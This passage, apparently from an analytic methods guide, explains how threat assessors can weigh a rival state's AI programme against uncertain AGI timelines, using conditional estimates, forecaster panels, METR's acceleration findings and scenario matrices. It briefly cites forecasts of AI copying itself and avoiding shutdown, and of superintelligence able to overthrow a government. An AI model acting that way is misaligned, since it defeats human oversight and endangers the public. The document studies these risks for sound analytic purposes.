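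Researchers could adapt Otzipka and Volbert's design to test ACH on AGI directly. They would randomly assign analysts a briefing that makes AGI look either close or remote, then give everyone the same file on a rival and ask half of each group to use ACH. The two groups' judgments could legitimately differ, because a rival is more likely to pursue something that can be built. Each analyst would therefore estimate the rival's intentions twice, once assuming that AGI is buildable by the stated date and once assuming that it is not. If the briefing still changed those estimates, the analysts' views of AGI would have biased their judgment of the rival.

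### When the average describes nobody

Averaging needs particular care with AGI, because it cancels errors only when people err in different directions. Suppose five analysts in a group of ten give AGI by 2035 a probability of 90 percent, and the other five give it 10 percent. The average is 50 percent, "roughly even chance" on the US scale, which none of them believes. Ten analysts with no idea either way would produce the same figure. A minister needs to know which kind of group produced the estimate, because two confident camps must be relying on different premises, which somebody could investigate.

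Small teams make this worse. If an agency picks three analysts at random from a large staff divided evenly between the camps, their average will be 90, 63, 37 or 10 percent, depending on how many come from each camp. A quarter of the time, all three will come from the same camp, and their agreement will look like corroboration.

The average is still useful to a government that has to act on a single number and cannot tell which camp is right. If the penalty for a forecast is the square of its distance from the outcome, a forecast of 50 percent always receives a penalty of 0.25, while picking a camp at random gives an average penalty of 0.41. But the assessment should print the spread beside the average, for example "five of ten analysts put this near 90 percent and five near 10". Analysts can safely average their answers to questions about the rival that do not split them into two camps,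 such as how many advanced chips it has.

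## Estimates that depend on when AGI arrives

A minister who sees the spread of opinion beside the average learns that the analysts disagree about AGI, but not how much the disagreement matters to the threat. A timeline-conditional estimate shows this because the analyst estimates the threat for each possible date of AGI's arrival and then weights the dates. The treatment of the *Qiushi* warning used two cases, AGI buildable by 2035 or not. Using several dates takes little more work, and it matters because a rival that gets AGI in 2029 has much longer to use it than one that gets it in 2038.

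The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the threat event and the AGI milestone. Word both so that two people who disagree today would agree afterwards on whether they had happened.
2. Divide the future into date brackets that do not overlap and leave no gaps. The last bracket is "not in the period", which covers both a later arrival and no arrival at all.
3. For each bracket, suppose that AGI arrives then, and estimate the probability of the threat event.
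4. Weight the brackets by giving each a probability. The weights must total 100 percent.
5. Multiply, add, and publish everything: the conditional estimates, the weights, their source, the date on which the team set them, and the total.

The milestone should be AGI built by anyone, not only by the rival. Otherwise the weights mix a question about technology with a question about the rival, and the analyst cannot use most published forecasts, which concern the first AGI in the world. The conditional estimates should cover whether the rival would build, buy or steal its own.

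Bracket boundaries should fall where the threat would change. If the rival's new chip factories open in 2031, that year is a better boundary than 2030. Three or four brackets are usually enough. Someone has to defend an estimate for each one, and splitting a question further tends to inflate the sum of the estimates.

It helps to do the third step before the fourth and to give them to different people. A specialist on the rival's armed forces can estimate what those forces would do with AGI in 2030 while thinking that date is absurd.

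### Two analysts and an air-defense network

In this invented example, the threat event is that, by the end of 2039, the rival can shut down its neighbor's air-defense network for a day by cyberattack alone. The milestone is AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all desk work, at a similar cost. Analysts A and B use the same conditional estimates but assign different probabilities to the arrival-date brackets.

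| When AGI arrives | Chance of the threat event | A's weight | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| 2031–2039 | 30% | 35% | 20% |
| Not by the end of 2039 | 5% | 25% | 75% |

They think an early AGI is the most dangerous because the rival would have nine years or more to get hold of it and adapt it. The 5 percent allows for a rival that manages the attack with lesser tools. The overall probability is the sum, over the brackets, of each weight times the conditional estimate:

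P(T) = w₁ × P(T | D₁) + w₂ × P(T | D₂) + w₃ × P(T | D₃)

Here T is the threat event, D₁ to D₃ are the three brackets and w₁ to w₃ are their weights.

A: 0.40 × 50 + 0.35 × 30 + 0.25 × 5 = 31.75, or about 32 percent

B: 0.05 × 50 + 0.20 × 30 + 0.75 × 5 = 12.25, or about 12 percent

On the US scale, A writes "unlikely" and B writes "very unlikely". They use the same numbers except for the weights, so the whole gap of about 20 points comes from the weights, and further argument about the rival would not close it.

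The table also makes it easy to check whether AGI matters to the question. Moving ten points of weight from "not by the end of 2039" to "by the end of 2030" adds 4.5 points to the total, which is a lot. If the conditional estimates had been 12, 11 and 10 percent, no choice of weights could have moved the total by more than two points, and the team could have left AGI out of the assessment.

### When the conditional estimates differ as well

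Suppose B also thinks the rival would be slow to use AGI, and gives 20, 10 and 5 percent for the three brackets. B's total falls to 6.75, or about 7 percent, and the gap with A grows to 25 points. Combining each analyst's weights with each analyst's conditional estimates gives four totals, which can be compared to see how much of that gap comes from the weights.

| | A's conditional estimates | B's conditional estimates |
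|---|---|---|
| A's weights | 32% | 13% |
| B's weights | 12% | 7% |

The share of the gap attributed to the weights depends on the order in which B adopts A's numbers. If B adopts the weights first, the total rises 6 points, from 7 to 13 percent, and A's conditional estimates then add the other 19. If B adopts the conditional estimates first, they add only 5.5 points, and the weights then add 19.5.

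Both answers are correct. Extra weight on an early AGI adds more to the total when an early AGI is more dangerous. Changing the weights alone adds 6 points, changing the conditional estimates alone adds 5.5, and the remaining 13.5 appear only when both change.

The team should therefore print all four totals and say something like, "We differ by 25 points. The difference in weights accounts for about 20 points using A's view of the rival and 6 using B's." If someone insists on a single figure, the team can average the two orders, which gives 12.75 points for the weights and 12.25 for the conditional estimates, and should label the result as an average. An analyst who reports only one order makes the disagreement look like one about AGI or one about the rival, and may not notice having made that choice.

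### Borrowing weights from a panel

An analyst with no defensible estimate of when AGI will arrive will often do better to borrow one. The largest regular source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's founding report, says respondents spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, a reasonable time for a questionnaire but not long for a question this hard.

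The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's latest AGI forecasts, from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If so, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

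The institute's heading over this result mentions "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". An analyst who copied that into a threat assessment would overstate the panel's view, because the dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying each by 0.8 gives roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The even-odds date is therefore somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (The multiplication is approximate, since the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

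Combining the panel's figures with the shared conditional estimates gives a total of 10 to 14 percent for the air-defense threat. The total is 10 percent if all of the panel's 20 percent falls in 2031–2039, and 14 percent if all of it falls by 2030. B's weights are close to the panel's, and A's are far from them.

The panel's question is about what most panelists will agree exists, so answering it means forecasting opinion as well as technology. Such questions are easy to misreport. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its summary of the panel's first results, after readers found an error in how it had framed the answers to one such question.

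Such panels may also expect progress too late. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Claude Mythos had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants in an earlier exercise, especially superforecasters, had underestimated AI's progress on three benchmarks. These errors justify moving some weight to earlier brackets, but because they concern narrow tests, they don't show how much.

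### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, draws on internal data about Anthropic's released and unreleased models and interviews with about 15 employees. METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace would not be surprising.

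*METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the 1.9-fold figure comes from a scale that merges many benchmarks and has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought AI might account for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training work independently.

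The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. That is the most important finding for anyone setting weights, and the hardest to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.)

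METR measured the speed of progress, and an analyst needs a premise about whether the acceleration will compound to turn that speed into a date. If progress stays at twice the old pace, a milestone that was ten years off at that pace is now five years off. If the acceleration compounds, the milestone is much closer. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation then implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Depending on the premise, an analyst using the same measurement could put most of the weight on "by the end of 2030" or leave much of it on later dates, so the premise belongs in the key assumptions table.

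### Individual forecasters in November 2026

Several people changed their forecasts sharply that month. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given even odds of this happening before 2029. The group changed its forecast mainly because of METR's report.

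The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel cites METR but relies more on mathematics, where AI went from struggling with high-school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. Patel argues that AI research suits current systems even better than mathematics does, because a laboratory can test whether a new training recipe works without a theory of why it works. Progress in mathematics is limited evidence for this comparison, because proofs are easy to check, while a training experiment can take weeks and many chips, and a recipe that raises a benchmark score may not make a model more useful.

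In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo discuss whether AI could speed up AI research so much, without more chips, that years of progress would take months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years and thinks the evidence is too thin to justify a higher estimate. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

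| Forecast | Milestone | Probability or date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 | Outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at limited cost | About 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 10 | Replaces the human researchers at an AI company | Likely in 2027 |
| Patel, November 13 | Matches the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
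| Kokotajlo, in Patel, November 27 | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, in Patel, November 27 | The same | 10–20% within three years |
| Erdil, in Patel, November 27 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Analysts cannot copy these estimates directly into the brackets, because the milestones differ. An AI that replaces AI researchers might still be poor at accountancy. AI better than any expert is a higher bar than the panel's AGI, so Kokotajlo's 50 percent looks like a minimum for the panel's milestone. But the panel also requires the system to be commercially available, and a laboratory could keep such a system to itself, so the probability could be lower.

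If the analyst ignores these differences, the probability of the air-defense threat is above 27 percent with Kokotajlo's forecast, about 20 percent with Erdil's two forecasts together, and 10 to 14 percent with the panel's figures. All three calculations use the same conditional estimates for the rival.

Some forecasts can't be used as weights because the milestone they predict already includes the threat. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a 1 in 3 chance, if there is no slowdown, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. An analyst who used that figure as the weight on early AGI and then multiplied it by the chance that AGI is dangerous would count the danger twice.

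An assessment can list two or three sets of weights, with the source, date and resulting total for each. The date matters as much as the author because forecasters revise their estimates. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a 2026 LessWrong post, records that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. A paper that cites "Kokotajlo's timeline" without a month could refer to any of several forecasts.

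### What researchers know about "if" questions

The Forecasting Research Institute has done most of the research on asking people conditional questions about AI. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, and which earlier events would change their answer. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, then posted the population question with the four most informative questions about earlier events, and invited the public to forecast the population question assuming each earlier event does or does not happen.

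A tree of this kind uses the same arithmetic as the date brackets. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives an example in which one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and another puts it at 1 percent. Both think some event has a 20 percent chance of happening. The first person would lower their estimate to 6.2 percent if the event happened and raise it to 29.7 percent if it did not, and 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. The second would raise theirs to 3.37 percent if it happened and lower it to 0.41 percent if it did not, which gives a weighted average of about 1. Conditional estimates that fail this check contain a mistake, and a reviewer can find it without knowing anything about AI.

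*Roots of Disagreement* reports a structured debate held in April and May 2023. The researchers recruited 11 domain experts who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and nine superforecasters and two experts who were not. Over eight weeks of reading, forecasting and arguing, participants in the unworried group spent a median of 80 hours and those in the worried group 31. They were asked to find "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

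The median forecast of catastrophe fell from 25 to 20 percent in the worried group and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent in the other. Little of this small convergence came from the debate, because three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received from policymakers and the public after GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining disagreement, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

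One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar body would find, by 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Knowing the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5, roughly 5 percent. The two groups also mostly disagreed about which questions mattered most. The worried group cared about research on making AI systems share human aims, while the unworried group looked for evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems actually seeking power. A list of indicators drawn up by one group may therefore not persuade the other.

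The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed. Staff at the study's funder and others in the effective altruism movement referred the worried experts. The result is still consistent with scientists' accounts of working with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of participants in such projects reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

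The debate study later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The institute also asked conditional questions more closely tied to practical decisions. With METR (2025), it asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how fast AI would progress, and how society would be affected, if evaluations produced certain hypothetical results. Fifteen months later, METR had an actual measurement of acceleration to compare with such hypothetical results.

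A July 2025 study of epidemics shows that conditional estimates can be useful even when the weights are wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters how AI affects the risk of human-caused epidemics, and found that recent capabilities could raise it two- to fivefold. Most of the experts had not expected AI to cross one critical threshold until 2030, but it did so in early 2025. Although their dates were off by about five years, officials could use their estimate of the consequences immediately.

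### Views of AGI inside the conditional estimates

The most serious objection to the technique is that it cannot fully separate an analyst's view of AGI from what the analyst imagines within each bracket. In the debate study, for example, the median probability that powerful AI, meaning AI better than people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, would exist by 2100 was 90 percent in the unworried group and 88 percent in the worried group. If catastrophe requires powerful AI, the worried group's probability of catastrophe given powerful AI was about 23 percent, and the unworried group's was about 0.13 percent. Swapping the two groups' probabilities of powerful AI would have moved the worried group's catastrophe forecast by about half a percentage point.

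Part of that disagreement was about timing after all, but for a different milestone. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median of 2045 and the unworried group 2450. A single bracket ending in 2100 hid this gap. Finer brackets and a second milestone would have shown more of the disagreement, though not all of it. The unworried group started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to large mammals after humans arrived.

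The same thing can happen to Analysts A and B. Both are told to assume that AGI arrives by 2030. A imagines steady improvement by widely known methods, which the rival could copy within months. B thinks AGI needs a breakthrough, and imagines a lucky discovery that one American laboratory keeps secret. So A estimates 50 percent and B estimates 20 percent, even though they assumed the same date.

One remedy is for the analysts to write down the route by which they assume AGI arrived in each bracket, then exchange routes. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, an essay on LessWrong, recommends adopting another person's breakdown of a problem and filling it in with one's own numbers. If B puts the threat at 45 percent on A's route, the two nearly agree about the rival and differ about how AGI will arrive, which is a question for technologists. If B still puts it at 20 percent, they disagree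 about the rival. Knowing the source of the disagreement is more useful to the minister than knowing only the original gap.

### Counting the same evidence twice

METR's report can affect an assessment in more than one place. Suppose B reads it and moves the weights from 5, 20 and 75 percent to 15, 30 and 55. With the shared conditional estimates, B's total rises from 12 to 19 percent. B then reasons that AI is speeding up everywhere and also raises the conditional estimates, from 50, 30 and 5 percent to 60, 40 and 10, which brings the total to 26.5 percent. The last 7 points are a mistake. The conditional estimates already assume a date of arrival, so news that the date is closer is no reason to change them.

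A simple test is to ask whether the evidence would still matter to someone who already knew when AGI would arrive. A new data center in the rival's capital would matter, because it affects how many copies of an AGI the rival could run. Most of METR's report would not matter, but the fact that it concerns an American company might. If AI is helping American laboratories pull ahead, the rival may get AGI later than they do, and the conditional estimates should go down. If they fell to 40, 25 and 5 percent, B's total would be about 16 percent.

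Analysts can also double-count evidence that forecasters have already used. Patel, Cotra, and Lifland and colleagues all cite METR's report. A team that notes three forecasts shifting in the same fortnight, and then adds the report as further support, counts it more than once, as ACH users did with correlated clues. It is better to ask what each forecaster believed before reading the report. For instance, Mowshowitz made only minor changes because earlier evidence had already persuaded him.

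### The branch that readers remember

Officials and journalists tend to repeat one number. A reader of B's table may remember "50 percent" and forget that B gives the condition a 5 percent chance. Writers also drop conditions. Lifland and colleagues state in their text that they assume no deliberate slowdown, but their subtitle is "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In its summary line on METR's assessment, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but omitted the words "on well-specified tasks".

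Listing what each bracket contributes to the total makes this harder. For B, using the shared conditional estimates, the chance that AGI arrives by 2030 and the threat follows is 2.5 percent. The corresponding figures are 6 percent for arrival in 2031–2039 and 3.75 percent for no AGI by 2039. The middle bracket contributes the most, although it is neither the most likely nor the most dangerous, and a reader could not tell this from the conditional estimates alone. The key judgment can then give both the total and its largest source: "We put the chance at about 12 percent, and about half of that comes from an arrival of AGI in the 2030s."

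A minister may still have good reason to concentrate on one branch. An official deciding whether to harden the air-defense network against the worst case needs the 50 percent estimate for that branch, but should also see the overall estimate of 2.5 percent.

### Scoring an estimate that begins with "if"

A forecast of "50 percent if AGI arrives by 2030" cannot be proved wrong if AGI does not arrive by then. In the example, at most one of the three conditional estimates will ever be tested. A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown has the same problem, because any serious government intervention would make it untestable. The analyst can partly fix this by also giving a probability for the slowdown.

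The weights are easier to score because, if the team worded the milestone well, everyone will know at the end of 2030 whether it has been reached. Under the squared-error rule, if AGI has not arrived, A's 40 percent gets a penalty of 0.16 and B's 5 percent gets 0.0025. If it has arrived, A's penalty is 0.36 and B's is 0.90.

The total also changes when a bracket passes. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030 and the analysts have learned nothing else, they should remove that bracket and scale up the others. A's remaining weights become 58 and 42 percent. A's total falls from 32 to about 20 percent, and B's falls from 12 to about 10 percent. The gap between them halves, although neither analyst has changed their opinion about the rival.

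*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters try to predict one another's judgments. Analysts could use it to score conditional estimates without waiting for the event. The method gives them a reason to think hard about a bracket that may never come about, and it shows which analysts don't know how informed colleagues see the problem. But it rewards agreement with the group, so it would not catch an error the whole group shares. A team using it to assess a rival's AI program would need to include forecasters from both AGI camps and score each analyst on predicting the opposite camp as well as their own.

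## Building alternative futures with and without AGI

A timeline-conditional estimate needs a probability for each possible AGI arrival date, and sometimes no one on a team has probabilities they can defend. Alternative futures analysis lets the team work out what each future would mean for current decisions without first estimating how likely it is. Analysts already like the method, and scenarios were the most common technique in the papers RAND reviewed.

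The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a focal question, tied to a decision and a date.
2. List the forces that could change the answer, and group those that move together.
3. Pick the two groups that matter most and are hardest to predict. Turn each into an axis with two contrasting ends.
4. Cross the axes to get four futures, and write a short account of how each comes about.
5. Name indicators for each future.
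6. Test the available policies against all four.

*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) divides the standard version into eight stages and adds a useful detail to the second step. Planners diagram the causes and effects for each group, ending in one outcome, such as the number of deaths in an epidemic, and at first leave open whether it will be high or low. For an AI program, chips, electricity and training methods might form one group, with the date of AGI as its outcome. Drawing the causes before choosing a direction probably makes it harder for a team to leave out an ending it dislikes.

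*The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn et al., 2019) defines scenario analysis as evaluating the impact of a small number of distinct, plausible futures. The method suits questions such as "What should we buy if our experts can't agree about AGI?" It also suits long periods, when a team suspects that it has not thought of every outcome. But a minister who asks how likely a rival is to shut down the air-defense network by 2039 needs a probability, and describing four scenarios does not answer the question.

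### Fixing AGI in every future, or making it an axis

The choice that most affects the result, made in step three, is whether to make AGI's arrival one of the axes or to assume AGI in every future and vary something else. Anthropic's two scenarios, for example, vary American policy and hold the arrival of transformative AI fixed.

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known set of eight AGI futures. It assumes that AGI, defined as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can, is possible and will be transformative. The eight scenarios come from crossing two axes, how many actors are developing AGI and who gains power from it.

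| | US gains power | US adversaries gain power | Both lose power | AGI development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In the last column's scenarios, AGI never arrives because people stop it. In the Corked Bottle, they judge it too dangerous to finish. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears falling permanently behind the US and takes drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan. None of the eight scenarios has laboratories keep trying to build AGI and fail, which is the outcome a skeptic of AGI thinks most likely.

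Mushroom Cloud Computing is useful even to readers who doubt that AGI is feasible. Pavel and colleagues point out that beliefs about AGI's strategic value, more than its actual abilities, could drive the conflict, so the danger requires only that leaders believe in AGI. They also list the assumptions under each scenario and acknowledge where these are weak. For example, the first scenario assumes that a lead in AI technology brings geopolitical advantage, which they say is unclear.

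The eight scenarios do not indicate how likely each future is. Pavel and colleagues chose futures for their impact, call the effects they study "perhaps unlikely but significant", and tested the scenarios in 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. Their second axis is an outcome, whereas the standard method would use a cause. This helps an official who wants to know how the US might lose, but it means the axes are not independent. If training becomes cheap, for instance, more actors will build AGI and it will be harder for the US to dominate, as Pavel and colleagues acknowledge.

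CNAS, which stipulates that AGI is imminent or already here, describes four phases: both the US and China are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp, only one has it, and both have it. The world could pass through these phases in order, so they help an official prepare for the next one. A skeptic can accept the first phase and will find advice there on managing a rivalry over AI. But no phase covers a pursuit that lasts for decades, or a world where only one country is seriously pursuing AGI.

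The second gap is awkward because CNAS itself found that AGI is not Beijing's guiding aim. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), published a few days after the report, says the two countries "continue to pursue dramatically different strategies". Whether the world is in the first phase therefore depends on how much effort toward AGI counts as pursuing it.

Supporters of assuming AGI in every future can reasonably point to *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, in which Mitre and Predd write that increasingly advanced AI will transform economies and militaries whether or not companies reach AGI soon. This justifies assuming very capable AI in every future, but not AGI, because some policies make sense only if machines can replace nearly all skilled workers.

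People can also imagine different things when a scenario stipulates AGI. RAND runs "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants advise a simulated national security adviser during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in the Two Moonshots scenario, the advice depended on how participants defined AGI and whether they believed the first country to build it would keep an advantage. The same problem arises when an estimate is conditional on AGI.

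Officials can treat AGI's arrival as uncertain without becoming complacent. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, based *AI National Security Scenarios* on a day-long exercise it held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister. AGI within five years was just one possibility in the range of AI futures the exercise covered, but CIGI still recommended that governments act immediately on the most challenging futures.

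Every scenario should assume that AGI arrives when the focal question begins "If AGI arrives". When the question is how to spend money before anyone knows whether AGI will arrive, its arrival should be an axis along which the scenarios vary.

### Four futures for Country B

Suppose Country A asks what it should do by 2028 to protect itself from Country B's AI program until 2035. The first axis is whether anyone has general AI by the end of 2032, meaning AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all desk work at a similar cost. The second is B's commitment to building general AI, which is strong if its government pools most of the country's advanced chips and best researchers in one project, and weak if it leaves the goal to companies and spends its own money on AI adoption.

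| | Strong commitment by B | Weak commitment by B |
|---|---|---|
| General AI by the end of 2032 | **State race:** B's project is at or near the frontier when general AI arrives | **Late scramble:** general AI arrives elsewhere, and B's government tries to buy, copy or steal it |
| No general AI by then | **Expensive bet:** B's project misses its goal but leaves huge data centers and good specialized systems | **Slow spread:** B and its rivals compete over who uses ordinary AI best |

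People who expect AGI tend to imagine the state race, and people who doubt it tend to imagine the slow spread, so most teams would think of these two futures without a structured technique. The best reason for doing the exercise is that it also produces the other two, which teams are more likely to miss.

In the late scramble scenario, B's ministries spend the 2020s putting modest models into factories and tax offices. A foreign laboratory builds general AI in 2031, and B's leaders conclude within weeks that they backed the wrong approach. Their approach may still work, because B has the robots, the trained staff and the habit of using AI, and could overtake the inventor in practical use if it gets a good model. The danger may be greatest before then, while B's leaders believe they are about to lose everything.

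In the "expensive bet" scenario, Country B pools its computing chips in 2028 and announces a national goal of building general AI. By 2032 the project has produced excellent hacking tools but no general AI. Country A's analysts, who took the project's success for granted, have persuaded their government to start a crash program, and perhaps to plan an attack. Both countries are less safe as a result, even though B's project failed.

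### Indicators that separate the futures

As with evidence in analysis of competing hypotheses, an indicator that fits every future is useless for choosing between them. Each indicator also needs a threshold. "B invests more in AI" will come true whatever happens, while "more than half of B's advanced chips are under one state authority by the end of 2029" might not.

| Indicator | State race | Late scramble | Expensive bet | Slow spread | Use |
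|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state authority controls over half of B's advanced chips | Yes | No | Yes | No | Shows commitment |
| Independent testers find AI that completes month-long office projects unsupervised | Yes | Yes | No | No | Shows progress towards general AI |
| Two years of ever larger training runs bring little gain on such projects | No | No | Yes | Yes | Shows a stall |
| B makes emergency purchases of foreign AI services | No | Yes | No | No | Picks out one future, but late |
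| B cuts its national project or changes its goal | No | No | Yes | No | Picks out one future, but late |
| B's leader calls AI a national priority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost none |
| B opens a very large data center | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost none |
| B's hackers steal a foreign company's AI model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost none |

Threat assessments are full of events like those in the last three rows. These events may matter for other reasons, and a stolen model is serious in any future, but it is a mistake to report them as signs of a state race.

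The first row is highly informative about B but doesn't show whether B will succeed. Country A could have perfect intelligence on the project and still be unable to tell a state race from an expensive bet. To tell them apart, it needs the evidence in the second and third rows, which comes from testing AI models anywhere in the world. An agency that gives the whole task to its B specialists will therefore miss that evidence.

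The two indicators that each identify a single future appear only once that future has arrived, so earlier warning has to come from pairs of indicators. For example, if testers find AI completing month-long projects while B's chips remain scattered among its companies, a late scramble is the future to prepare for.

### Do scenarios improve judgment?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that working through scenarios can make forecasts less accurate. *Expert Political judgment*, a set of course notes on Tetlock's 2005 book of almost the same name, describes the main study. For almost 20 years, Tetlock asked experts to divide ten points among three possible outcomes of political and economic events, according to how likely each was. The book also reports experiments in which specialists worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Imagining how each outcome might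 come about led them to raise its probability, so their totals ran well past 100 percent, consistent with the unpacking effect. The experts who drew on many ideas, and who forecast best in the rest of the study, were affected most because they found it easy to see how every story might come true.

*Better forecasting*, from the same course, reports a later, contrary result from a four-year forecasting project that Tetlock helped to lead. Some forecasters received less than an hour a year of training in scenario development, which covered assumptions, driving forces, and best and worst cases. Their accuracy improved by around 10 percent, about as much as that of forecasters who learned to use base rates. The scenario training also taught that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100 percent, which may explain why it didn't do the damage that Tetlock had seen earlier. But those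 forecasters answered well-defined questions that were soon resolved, which is easier than writing four accounts of the 2030s.

Practitioners reply that scenarios shouldn't be judged on accuracy, because they aren't forecasts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, quoted in *Technology Support for Collaborative Preparation of Emergency Plans*, defines a scenario as "one alternative image of how the future can unfold". Pavel and colleagues likewise write that their scenarios are not predictions. The reply is fair, but if scenarios are meant to make people consider a wider range of futures, supporters should show that they do.

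Derbyshire and colleagues tested one part of the claim. During the coronavirus pandemic they gave each participant a current figure and a diagram of the forces behind either further waves of the virus in the UK or changes in the UK housing market. Participants then gave a high and a low value for the future. One group was asked for extreme values that were still "probable", another for values that were still "plausible", and a third for "surprising" ones. Scenario planners normally say "plausible", on the theory that it frees people from thinking about odds. The "plausible" and "probable" groups gave ranges that did not differ significantly, while the "surprising" group gave more extreme values than either. Using a simple or a complex diagram made no difference.

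Derbyshire and colleagues think this happens because people judge plausibility by what has happened before. If so, the usual instruction to build "plausible" futures lets analysts' prior beliefs about feasibility shape the futures again. A team that finds AGI far-fetched will drop that axis in step three without argument, and a team that takes AGI for granted will drop the futures without it. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Pavel and colleagues quote, described "a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

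It is easy to ask analysts for surprising extremes instead of plausible ones. An analyst who thinks 2031 and 2045 are the plausible extremes for AGI's arrival might answer 2027 and "never" when asked for surprising ones. People who expect AGI soon need to consider "never", just as skeptics need to consider 2027. A wider range is not necessarily more accurate, however. The experiment also measured single numbers from individuals, so nobody knows whether the change leads teams to better scenarios or officials to better decisions.

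### Whether to attach probabilities

Shell, the oil company that made scenario planning famous, avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s. The main reason to avoid them, given by Derbyshire and colleagues, is that assigning probabilities requires a list of every possible outcome, and surprises come from outcomes that nobody listed. A team can acknowledge this problem by adding an "other" category, but it will be just as unprepared for whatever falls into it.

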